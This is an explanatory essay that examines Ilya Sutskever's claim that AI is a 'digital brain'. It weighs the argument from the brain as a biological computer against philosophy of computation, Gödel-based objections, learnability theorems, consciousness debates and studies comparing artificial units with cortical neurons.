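# Is AI a Digital Brain, and Can Intelligence Be Improved Apart from the Tasks It Serves?

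## The claim that AI is a digital brain, and the two questions it raises

"Digital brain" is a name for an artificial neural network, a computer program loosely modeled on nerve cells that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. ChatGPT and the other chatbots of the 2020s run on these networks. The name is tied to an argument that the human brain is a sort of computer, so a digital computer should be able to do what a brain does, and AI should eventually do everything that people do.

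The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever is a prominent advocate of this argument. According to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, he was a graduate student in 2012 when he developed AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. The network identified objects in pictures far more accurately than its competitors. He later co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and then Safe Superintelligence. He gave his TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, on 17 October 2023, while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. In it he said that AI is "nothing but digital brains inside large computers". He granted that the digital brains of that year were much less smart than biological ones and had "strange gaps", but he expected them to match human brains one day and then surpass them.

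He compressed the reasoning further on 6 June 2025, when the University of Toronto gave him an honorary degree. In the extracts that Jim Shimabukuro published, Sutskever predicts that AI will do everything people can do. He says he is sure because "the brain is a biological computer", so why should a digital computer, a digital brain, not do the same things? He called this the one-sentence summary. His timeline was loose (three years, five, maybe ten), and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* describes him as relying more on intuition than on technical detail. That description is fair, though he was giving a graduation speech. Fifteen months later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the prediction in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*.

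### Neurons, weights and training

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections among them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) outlines how neurons work. A neuron's branching arms, the dendrites, catch chemical messengers that other neurons release. Some of these messengers make the neuron more likely to activate, and others make it less likely. When it activates, a burst of electricity runs down its long tail, the axon, and triggers the release of messengers to the next neurons. The junction between two neurons is a synapse, and a brain learns largely by strengthening some connections and weakening others.

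An artificial neuron keeps only the skeleton of this. It is a small calculation:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are incoming numbers, such as the brightness of points in a picture or the outputs of other artificial neurons. Each w is a weight, the counterpart of a synapse's strength. An input with a large positive weight counts heavily in favour of activity, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The number b, the bias, makes the unit easier or harder to activate. The function f turns the total into the output y. One common choice of f leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

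Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total drops to −0.1, which f turns into an output of 0.

Learning means changing the weights. Suppose the right output for the original inputs was 1, so the unit fell short by 0.5. A standard rule moves each weight by a small step size times the shortfall times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, to 0.85. The second rises by 0.025, to −0.375, and the bias rises by 0.05, to −0.05. The same inputs now give 0.6125. After enough repetitions, the output settles close to 1 without anyone having to work out what the weights should be.

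Engineers arrange such units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. "Deep learning" is learning with many layers. The function f is necessary because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. In a deep network the error is measured only at the output, so it is hard to tell which earlier weights to change, and by how much. The backpropagation algorithm solves this by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error.

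A network also needs something to learn. In pre-training, it processes very large amounts of text and, at each point, predicts what comes next. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview, Sutskever explained the method through OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (its weights and biases) that trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. Sutskever used the example of a detective novel to explain why such a simple task teaches a network so much. Near the end, the detective names the culprit, and a system that predicts that one word well must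 have learned a good deal about the plot.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good grades more likely. AlphaGo used this method to reach superhuman performance at the board game Go, according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*. Chatbot developers now use it after pre-training, often on tasks that are easy to grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a test.

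Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Sutskever said in the same podcast that for years academics found it dull to build datasets and kept testing new algorithms on the established ones. Larger networks need more data to do better, so they gained little on datasets of fixed size, and the benchmarks of the time didn't show what they could do.

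### From McCulloch and Pitts to deep learning

The comparison between nerve cells and computing parts is slightly older than the modern computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not. It fires when at least a fixed number of its incoming synapses are active, unless an inhibitory synapse is active too. A neuron with two incoming synapses computes "and" if both must be active for it to fire, and "or" if one is enough. By joining these neurons, they could build a net to compute any logical condition on a finite stretch of past inputs, except conditions that would require a neuron to fire when no input had been active.

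They also stated a larger result, about an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. A net of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can compute exactly what Turing's machines can, if it has a tape and the means to read and write on it. Much of the material for Sutskever's one-sentence summary was therefore available eighty years earlier. The neurons in these nets had fixed connections, while the connections between real neurons change as an animal learns. McCulloch and Pitts showed how a fixed net could stand in for a changing one, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

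The mathematician John von Neumann applied the comparison to engineering in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), which set out the design that most later computers followed. He described the design partly in biological terms, comparing the arithmetic unit, control unit and memory to the brain's associative neurons, and the input and output devices to its sensory and motor neurons. So the resemblance between brains and computers comes partly from the first computer designers, or at least the vocabulary for it does.

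Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures he prepared for Yale, published in 1958, after his death, as *The Computer & the Brain*. Readers still disagree about its conclusion. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes him as finding in the nervous system a "prima facie digital character", since a nerve pulse is either present or absent, like a binary 1 or 0. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a foreword to the 2012 edition, reads the book as establishing that the brain and the computer are essentially equivalent. But von Neumann evidently meant "prima facie" as a real qualification, since he titled one late section "Not Digital but Statistical" and the last one "The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics".

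Machines that learned came next. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that connections in the brain grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right. The New York Times covered the perceptron 65 years before the TED talk, under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces.

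The enthusiasm faded after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert exposed the limits of perceptrons with a single layer. The textbook example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero. To stay off when neither input is on, it needs b to be zero or less. But then w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, so the unit fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights fixes this, but adding a second layer does. Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers until backpropagation caught on, after Hinton and his colleagues published an influential paper on it in 1986. According to Quanta Magazine, networks still had only about three layers in the 1990s and reached dozens and then hundreds in the 2010s, once engineers had learned to run the calculations in parallel.

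By then the engineering was drifting away from the brain. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and neither did the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes the transformer as strikingly un-brain-like, partly because it lacks the recurrent connections of the networks it displaced. Sussillo (2026), who has worked in both neuroscience and AI for almost two decades, writes in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* that the two fields have diverged. The phrase "digital brain" therefore reached its widest audience when AI drew less on brain science than it had in Rosenblatt's day.

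### Three claims in one phrase

Whether that drift matters depends on what the phrase asserts, and it can assert at least three things.

The claim that AI is a digital brain can be about structure, meaning that artificial networks are built like brains. The TED talk suggests this. Sutskever was more guarded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), a conversation from the April before. He called the likeness between artificial and biological neurons a "bold conjecture" of the 1940s that holds "if you squint". He still reasoned that if the two sorts of neuron are not that different, then a large network that predicts the next word very well may not be that different from a person talking. Many neuroscientists reject the likeness, and their evidence bears directly on the structural claim.

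The claim in the Toronto sentence is that a digital computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. This does not depend on how anyone builds AI today. A computer might match a brain by running a program of an entirely different design, or by simulating the brain's cells one at a time, however slowly. Whether the claim is true depends on the theory of computation, the physics of the brain, and what one means by calling the brain a computer.

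Sutskever also forecast at Toronto that AI will come to do all the things people do, "not just some of them, but all of them". For this to happen, somebody has to find the right program, run it at an affordable cost, and give it the data and experience it needs.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A digital computer could do everything a brain does even if artificial networks are nothing like brains. A computer might be capable of this in principle, but the program could still be a century away. The forecast could come true even if the brain is not a computer, because two systems can perform the same task by unrelated means. Sutskever's Toronto argument moves from a possibility ("why can't") to a forecast ("will"), and that step needs its own support. The first of the two questions that the digital brain raises is whether this argument holds up under such scrutiny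 and, if it does, how remarkable human intelligence would look.

### Building a better brain

The second question comes from treating intelligence as something a brain has. In the TED talk, the brain is the "seat of intelligence" in both people and machines. If so, it seems that one could build a better brain, as one might build a stronger engine, and it would do better at whatever task it took on. Sutskever also expected AI to work on the next generation of AI, so each brain would help produce a better one. This view assumes that there is raw intelligence, an ability that helps across many tasks and can be increased without any particular task in mind.

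His own examples are less clear-cut. The case study in the talk is an AI doctor that is superior because it has complete knowledge of the medical literature and billions of hours of clinical experience, is always available and costs very little. Most of these advantages come from knowledge, practice and price, and almost none from raw intelligence.

In the 2022 podcast, he preferred to judge a computer's intelligence by how many of the things people can do it can also do. He found formal definitions less useful and declined to define intelligence apart from tasks. Read strictly, this view implies that there is no better brain to build apart from adding skills, where a skill is good performance at one kind of task.

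GPT-3 gives some support to each side. It was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could summarise, converse and write verse, which nobody had programmed it to do. That looks like one general ability applied to many tasks. But Sutskever thought that a GPT with far more data and computing power, and no other change, would probably not beat the world chess champion unless somebody happened to have uploaded a great deal of high-quality chess to the internet. If he is right, the limit would lie in the data, and a bigger network would not remove it.

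"Apart from tasks" has more than one meaning. It may concern whether anyone can define intelligence without mentioning tasks or raise it without training on particular ones, or whether more of it is worth having before anyone uses it. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, someone who thinks, as Sutskever did in 2022, that the only useful measure of intelligence is what a system can do may still believe that one well-chosen kind of training improves performance nearly everywhere.

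## The argument from biological computer to digital computer

The word "so" carries most of the reasoning in Sutskever's one-sentence summary. The brain is a biological computer, so why can't a digital computer do the same things? Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Human abilities come from physical processes in the brain.
2. For cognitive tasks, what counts is how a system processes information, not which material does the processing.
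3. A universal computer can carry out that processing as accurately as the tasks require.
4. It can do so with resources that people can build and pay for.
5. People can find the right program, for instance by training a network.

If the first three premises are true, they show only that some digital computer could do all the cognitive work that a person does. That computer might be far too large and slow to be practical. To predict what actual AI systems will do, Sutskever also needs the premises about resources and about finding the program.

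### The brain, the body and the notebook

Few scientists doubt that thinking depends on physical processes in the brain, but some doubt that the brain does it alone. According to the embodied view of cognition, many abilities depend on the body and its constant interaction with its surroundings. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate, without working out where it will land. Defenders of extended cognition count some tools as parts of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down, and argued that his notebook serves as his memory. The weaker claim that thinking often relies on tools is hard to dispute, since most people need pen and paper to multiply two five-digit numbers.

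Neither view gives a reason why a computer could not have the same abilities. A robot has a body, and a chatbot that writes out its intermediate steps has a sort of notebook. But there is more to build, because the machine now has to match a brain with a body, tools and years of practice in using them. "All the things that we can do" includes lifting a patient out of bed. The objection therefore weakens forecasts about software in data centres more than it weakens the claim that a machine with human abilities is possible.

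Some enactivists, who hold that a mind arises from an organism's activity in its environment, go further and argue that no computation can even approximate the coupling between a system and its environment. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the fourteen objections to digital consciousness that it classifies. If the objection also applied to skills, giving a digital system a robot body wouldn't help. But digital controllers already keep robots upright by reading sensors and correcting motors many times a second, so an enactivist would have to point to a human skill for which no rate of correction is fast enough.

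### Whether the material matters

A person, an abacus and a pocket calculator can all add 17 and 25, although they are physically very different. According to the second premise, cognitive tasks in general are like addition in this way. A familiar objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. One reply, which appears in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Whether the objection applies depends on what the process is supposed to produce. A hurricane moves air and water, whereas translating a text or proving a theorem produces information, and a correct proof is correct whatever produced it.

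The best-known attack on the idea that a mind is a program is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols. He uses a rule book in his own language to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and the rules are so good that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. The man understands none of the Chinese, yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because rules for manipulating symbols (syntax) do not give them meaning (semantics). Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room may understand Chinese even if he does not.

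That dispute matters less to Sutskever's argument than the story's assumption that the room's replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle denied that the room understands Chinese, but he didn't dispute its performance, so anyone who needed a letter answered in Chinese could use it.

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle attacked the claim that the brain is a computer at all. He compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor is defined by its physical effect, so it can't be made out of pigeons. On the textbook definition, a computer is anything whose states somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, so in principle one could be built from cats, mice and cheese. Searle argued that, on that definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the steps of the program. A big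 enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs, so we learn nothing about the brain by calling it a digital computer. He thought the claim had no clear sense, rather than that it was false, because observers assign computation to physical processes instead of discovering it in them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* has a smaller example of the same problem. A rock in the morning sun passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 "0", and T+1 and T+3 "1", the rock has computed 0101, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. The usual remedy is to require that the labels also fit what would have happened under other conditions. A working circuit in state 0 would go to state 1 at any time of day, but a rock at temperature T warms up in the morning and cools down in the evening, so it isn't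 computing. Chalmers adds that the physical states must cause one another, and that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the machine.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. It defines a computing system as a mechanism with organised parts that have functions, where one function of the whole system is to transform physical variables according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of those variables, such as high and low voltages in a sequence, so that a system made of other materials could follow it too. A stomach has organised parts and a function, but it does not compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food. The account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, Piccinini can say it failed to compute the sum, whereas on a looser account it successfully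 computed some other function.

Searle anticipated such repairs. He expected a tighter definition of computation to rule out the wall, but thought somebody would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. Piccinini responds in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, on The Brains Blog, by defining a function as a causal contribution to the goals of organisms, which requires organisms but no outside interpreter. If every computation needed an interpreter, he argues, minds could not be computational without an infinite regress. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that Piccinini's mechanistic account either counts too many things as computers or leaves out the computations that brains are supposed to perform.

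Sutskever's argument doesn't require the brain to be a biological computer. Even Searle thought it obvious that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, in the sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. A simulation of a translator's brain would produce translations whether or not the brain itself computes. Calling the brain a biological computer also leaves a gap in the argument, because some computers are analogue, and a digital computer does not automatically match an analogue one.

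### The limits of a universal computer

A universal computer cannot compute every function, though people often say it can. An infinite list can include every possible program, but the functions that assign an output to every string of symbols are too numerous for any list, so most of them have no program. One example is the halting function, which outputs whether any given program will ever stop. The third premise fails if human thought includes a function that no program can compute.

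The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought it does. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any such system, Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So a consistent system does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

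Lucas then argued that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. Its initial assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules, and the statements it produces as true are the theorems. Each machine therefore has a sentence that it cannot produce as true, though a person can see that it is true. Adding that sentence to the axioms, or adding a rule that generates such sentences endlessly, only creates a new machine with a new sentence it cannot produce. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind, but he allowed that people might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect.

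The standard answer is that a person can see only that G is true if the machine is consistent, which the machine can also prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam raised this with Lucas before the paper appeared. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs.

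Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them, and not a settled policy. But mathematicians can take a long time to notice. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Paul Benacerraf objected separately that nobody can construct the sentence G for a system without thoroughly understanding its rules. The system that describes a human mind may be far too complicated for that, so people might be machines with a sentence G that no one ever finds.

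The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave it a new form in 1994. In the new version, he assumed that a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound, and that the enlarged system of F plus the assumption that she is F is sound too. She can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. The enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, yet by assumption it describes everything she can work out. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that no formal system captures her reasoning, and went on to look for the source of consciousness in quantum processes inside cells. Chalmers thinks the weakest step is her claim to know that she is sound, and tries to show that this claim leads to a contradiction.

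In 1951 Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem does not settle which is true. A recent paper, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), disputes the limitation that Lucas relied on. It argues that the unprovable sentence expresses more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the proper sense. The older answers to Lucas do not depend on that result. Lucas's argument hardly matters for chatbots. A chatbot is a program, but it will sometimes contradict itself about arithmetic, so nobody can use Gödel's theorem to name a truth that it could never assert.

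A more practical objection is that brains are partly analogue. Voltages in a neuron vary continuously, while a digital computer works with a limited number of digits. If physical quantities are continuous, no computer can calculate most of their exact values, but tasks don't require exact values. Suppose a neuron's membrane voltage starts 10 millivolts above its resting level, and this excess decays at a rate proportional to its size, leaving 3.68 millivolts after 20 milliseconds. A computer that subtracts 5% of the remaining excess every millisecond gets 3.58. If it instead subtracts 0.5% every tenth of a millisecond, it gets 3.67, with about a tenth of the error.

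Approximation doesn't always work so well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, success depends on the system's dynamics, how much people know about it and the computing power available. In a chaotic system small errors grow quickly, which is why forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. They can still simulate realistic weather, and a digital brain has to meet the same standard. It has to do the task as well as a person does, but it does not have to match exactly what a particular person would say, since even the same person does not do a task in exactly the same way twice.

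The third premise is therefore well supported but unproven. Every computing device built so far computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, even calls brains approximate Turing machines.

### Time, memory and energy

A universal computer may need more time and memory to run a program than anyone will ever have. If some mental task took 2ⁿ steps for an input of n symbols, an input of 100 symbols would take about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years. Campero and colleagues list an objection of this kind, that the processing behind consciousness might be too complex to implement in practice, and it applies to abilities as well.

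The best reply is the brain itself, which works in real time and fits inside a skull, so whatever it does cannot take an astronomical number of its own steps. A digital copy would need extra computation to imitate cells with circuits, and nobody knows how much, since estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. But AI does not have to copy the brain. A pocket calculator multiplies with far fewer parts than a person uses, because its method is more direct. Engineers can only find out whether every human ability has a practical digital method by building systems and measuring the resources they use.

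### Finding the program

Sutskever relies on learning to supply the program. He told the Toronto graduates that an AI could also do "anything which I can learn." The Decoder reports that in late 2024 he had indicated that the previous ways of scaling up AI had reached their limits and that the field needed new approaches. So he was claiming only that some method would work, which need not be an existing one.

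In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time. Yet they call the idea that cognition is a form of computation a useful conceptual tool. Their argument shows that someone can accept that human-like AI is possible in principle and still reject the forecast that it will be built.

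The mathematics is clearest in a critique by Guerzhoy (2024), *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-like abilities. An idealised engineer called Dr Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does a little better than guessing:

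Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that would pass as human in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of a blind guess. The margin ε can be small, provided it does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. This is a very weak requirement for human-like AI, and the theorem is that no efficient method can meet it in general.

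The proof is a reduction, meaning it turns a fast solution to Dr Ingenia's problem into a fast solution to a problem that mathematicians already know to be hard. The input to the hard problem is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. A fast learner would make this easy, because one could run it on the labelled strings and check whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. Since the problem is hard, no such learner can exist.

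Guerzhoy accepts that a version of this reasoning is valid, but he denies that it applies to human behaviour. The reduction requires a learner that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. Some of these sources can't be learned, such as a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Dr Ingenia only needs a learner that can learn from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. To show the error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of pictures in ImageNet, the collection on which Sutskever and his colleagues trained AlexNet. The same proof would then show that what AlexNet did was intractable. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

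Learners also have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. AlexNet looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. No bias suits every problem, so the fifth premise depends on somebody finding biases that suit human abilities. Defenders of the theorem might argue instead that some algorithms people carry out may be very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually carry out long algorithms on paper, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He does not claim to have proved that learning can produce human-like AI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that it is not inevitable.

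Neither side has a theorem, so the evidence has to come from systems that people have built. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

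These proofs show that, for at least some research mathematics, training produced programs that can do the work and companies could afford to run them. A forecast needs both premises. The proofs also support Guerzhoy's point about worst cases. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a proof of limited length, but the AI systems found these proofs without one. The proofs do not refute Lucas, who never denied that a machine could beat mathematicians at theorem after theorem.

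But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A proof checker can grade an attempt quickly and with little computation, which is ideal for reinforcement learning, and mathematicians have written down much of what they know. Much of programming is similar, but in nursing or running a school, results arrive late, people disagree about what counts as success, and much of the skill is never written down. The proofs of 2026 make it more plausible that AI will master these jobs, but only to the extent that the same methods work when grading is slow and unreliable.

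### Doing and experiencing

The five premises of Sutskever's Toronto argument concern what a system can do, so they do not establish whether an intelligent computer would be conscious. They could all be true of a machine that did everything people do but felt nothing. Sutskever said in his TED talk that his interest in AI began with consciousness. At five or six, he was struck by the strangeness of having experiences at all, and when he later learned about AI, he hoped that an intelligent computer might teach people something about their own consciousness.

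Campero and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, describe consciousness in this sense as there being "something it is like" to be a system. The feeling of a scraped knee is an example. To conclude that a digital brain would have such feelings, one needs a further premise, which philosophers call computational functionalism, that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. Chalmers accepts a version of it and has argued that it could hold even if consciousness is something beyond the physical world. A law of nature might link experience to computational organisation, so that any system with the right organisation would have experience, whether it was made of silicon or neurons.

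Even with this premise, a machine that matches human performance might not be conscious. Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different steps, and functionalists disagree about whether the steps matter for consciousness. Campero and colleagues attribute to Turing the view that only inputs and outputs matter, and to Chalmers the view that the algorithm matters too. If Chalmers is right, a faithful simulation of a brain could be conscious while a chatbot that gave all the same answers was not.

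The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), rejects the functionalist premise and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen prize (Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*), he calls consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation". One reason, given in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism as well. The objection that a simulated hurricane gets nothing wet is much stronger against claims about consciousness than against claims about performance. If experience is more like getting wet than like adding numbers, simulating it will not produce it. A participant in the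 discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* who leans towards functionalism admits to having seen no really compelling argument that experience is like adding.

Seth's opponents ask which property of living things matters for consciousness, and why. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two versions of the biological view and finds neither entirely compelling. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's position but thinks Seth was probably wrong to build it on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that Seth is open to the possibility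 of consciousness in machines that are unlike today's and "in some relevant sense alive".

Moral status also depends on this dispute. Many philosophers hold that a being's interests count for their own sake only if it is conscious, and in particular if it can feel pleasure or pain. Ability is a poor guide to that. A mouse can presumably suffer though it cannot prove a theorem, and a digital brain might prove theorems without being able to suffer. Campero and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about the fourteen objections, recommend assigning a probability to each. If any probability of digital consciousness remains after that, they think the prospect deserves attention.

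## How alike artificial networks and brains are

A digital computer could match a brain's abilities without resembling one, but Sutskever has relied on a similarity between artificial networks and brains to predict what a network of a given depth can do. How similar they are depends partly on whether one compares single cells, learning methods, patterns of activity or hardware.

### One neuron and one unit

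A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, is more complicated than an artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs spread over its dendrites, and the effect of one input can depend on the activity of nearby inputs. To measure the difference, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) looked for the smallest artificial network that could imitate a single cell in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*.

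Nobody can record every input and output of a living neuron, so the researchers used a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They fed it random inputs and trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether it would fire. They first tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook simplification in which voltage builds up until it crosses a threshold. One artificial unit was enough to predict this neuron's firing when given the last 80 milliseconds of input.

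The detailed cell was much harder to model. Ordinary networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, did not fit it well in any arrangement the researchers tried. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at each moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it did not, the network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first 99.1% of the time.

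*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in *Neuron*, gives a range of five to eight layers and traces most of the depth to the NMDA receptor. This receptor is a channel that lets in current when a chemical messenger arrives, but only if the voltage around it is already raised. Synapses therefore strengthen one another's effects when they are active close together on a branch, but not when they are scattered over the cell. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) could imitate it.

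Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). This doesn't necessarily mean that a real neuron is 1,000 times as complex. A better design might need fewer units, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had nearly levelled off at four layers. But the experiment compares one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine, and real cells may do more. Human cells probably do. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks had more trouble imitating human cells than the corresponding rat cells, partly because human dendrites are larger and branch more. Although no single-layer perceptron can respond only when exactly one of two inputs is active,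 some dendrites can, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*.

So it is badly wrong to equate one unit with one neuron. But the experiment also partly supports the idea of a digital brain. The artificial network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it had learned to imitate, so most of the simulation of the cell's membranes and channels was unnecessary for predicting when the cell would fire.

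### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

The comparison of units with neurons matters most for an argument that Sutskever made at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024. A busy neuron might fire a hundred times a second, so each step from one neuron to the next takes around 10 milliseconds. People can do some things, such as recognising a familiar face, in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can pass through only about ten neurons in a row, even if millions work in parallel. If an artificial neuron does roughly what a real one does, then a ten-layer network with enough units in each layer could do the same computation, so some setting of its weights must do the task, and training only has to find it.

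The reasoning goes back to at least 1982, when the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in half a second and concluded that it must do a great deal in parallel. Sutskever's confidence in deep networks dates from 2010, when James Martens, then a fellow student in Toronto, trained a ten-layer network from scratch.

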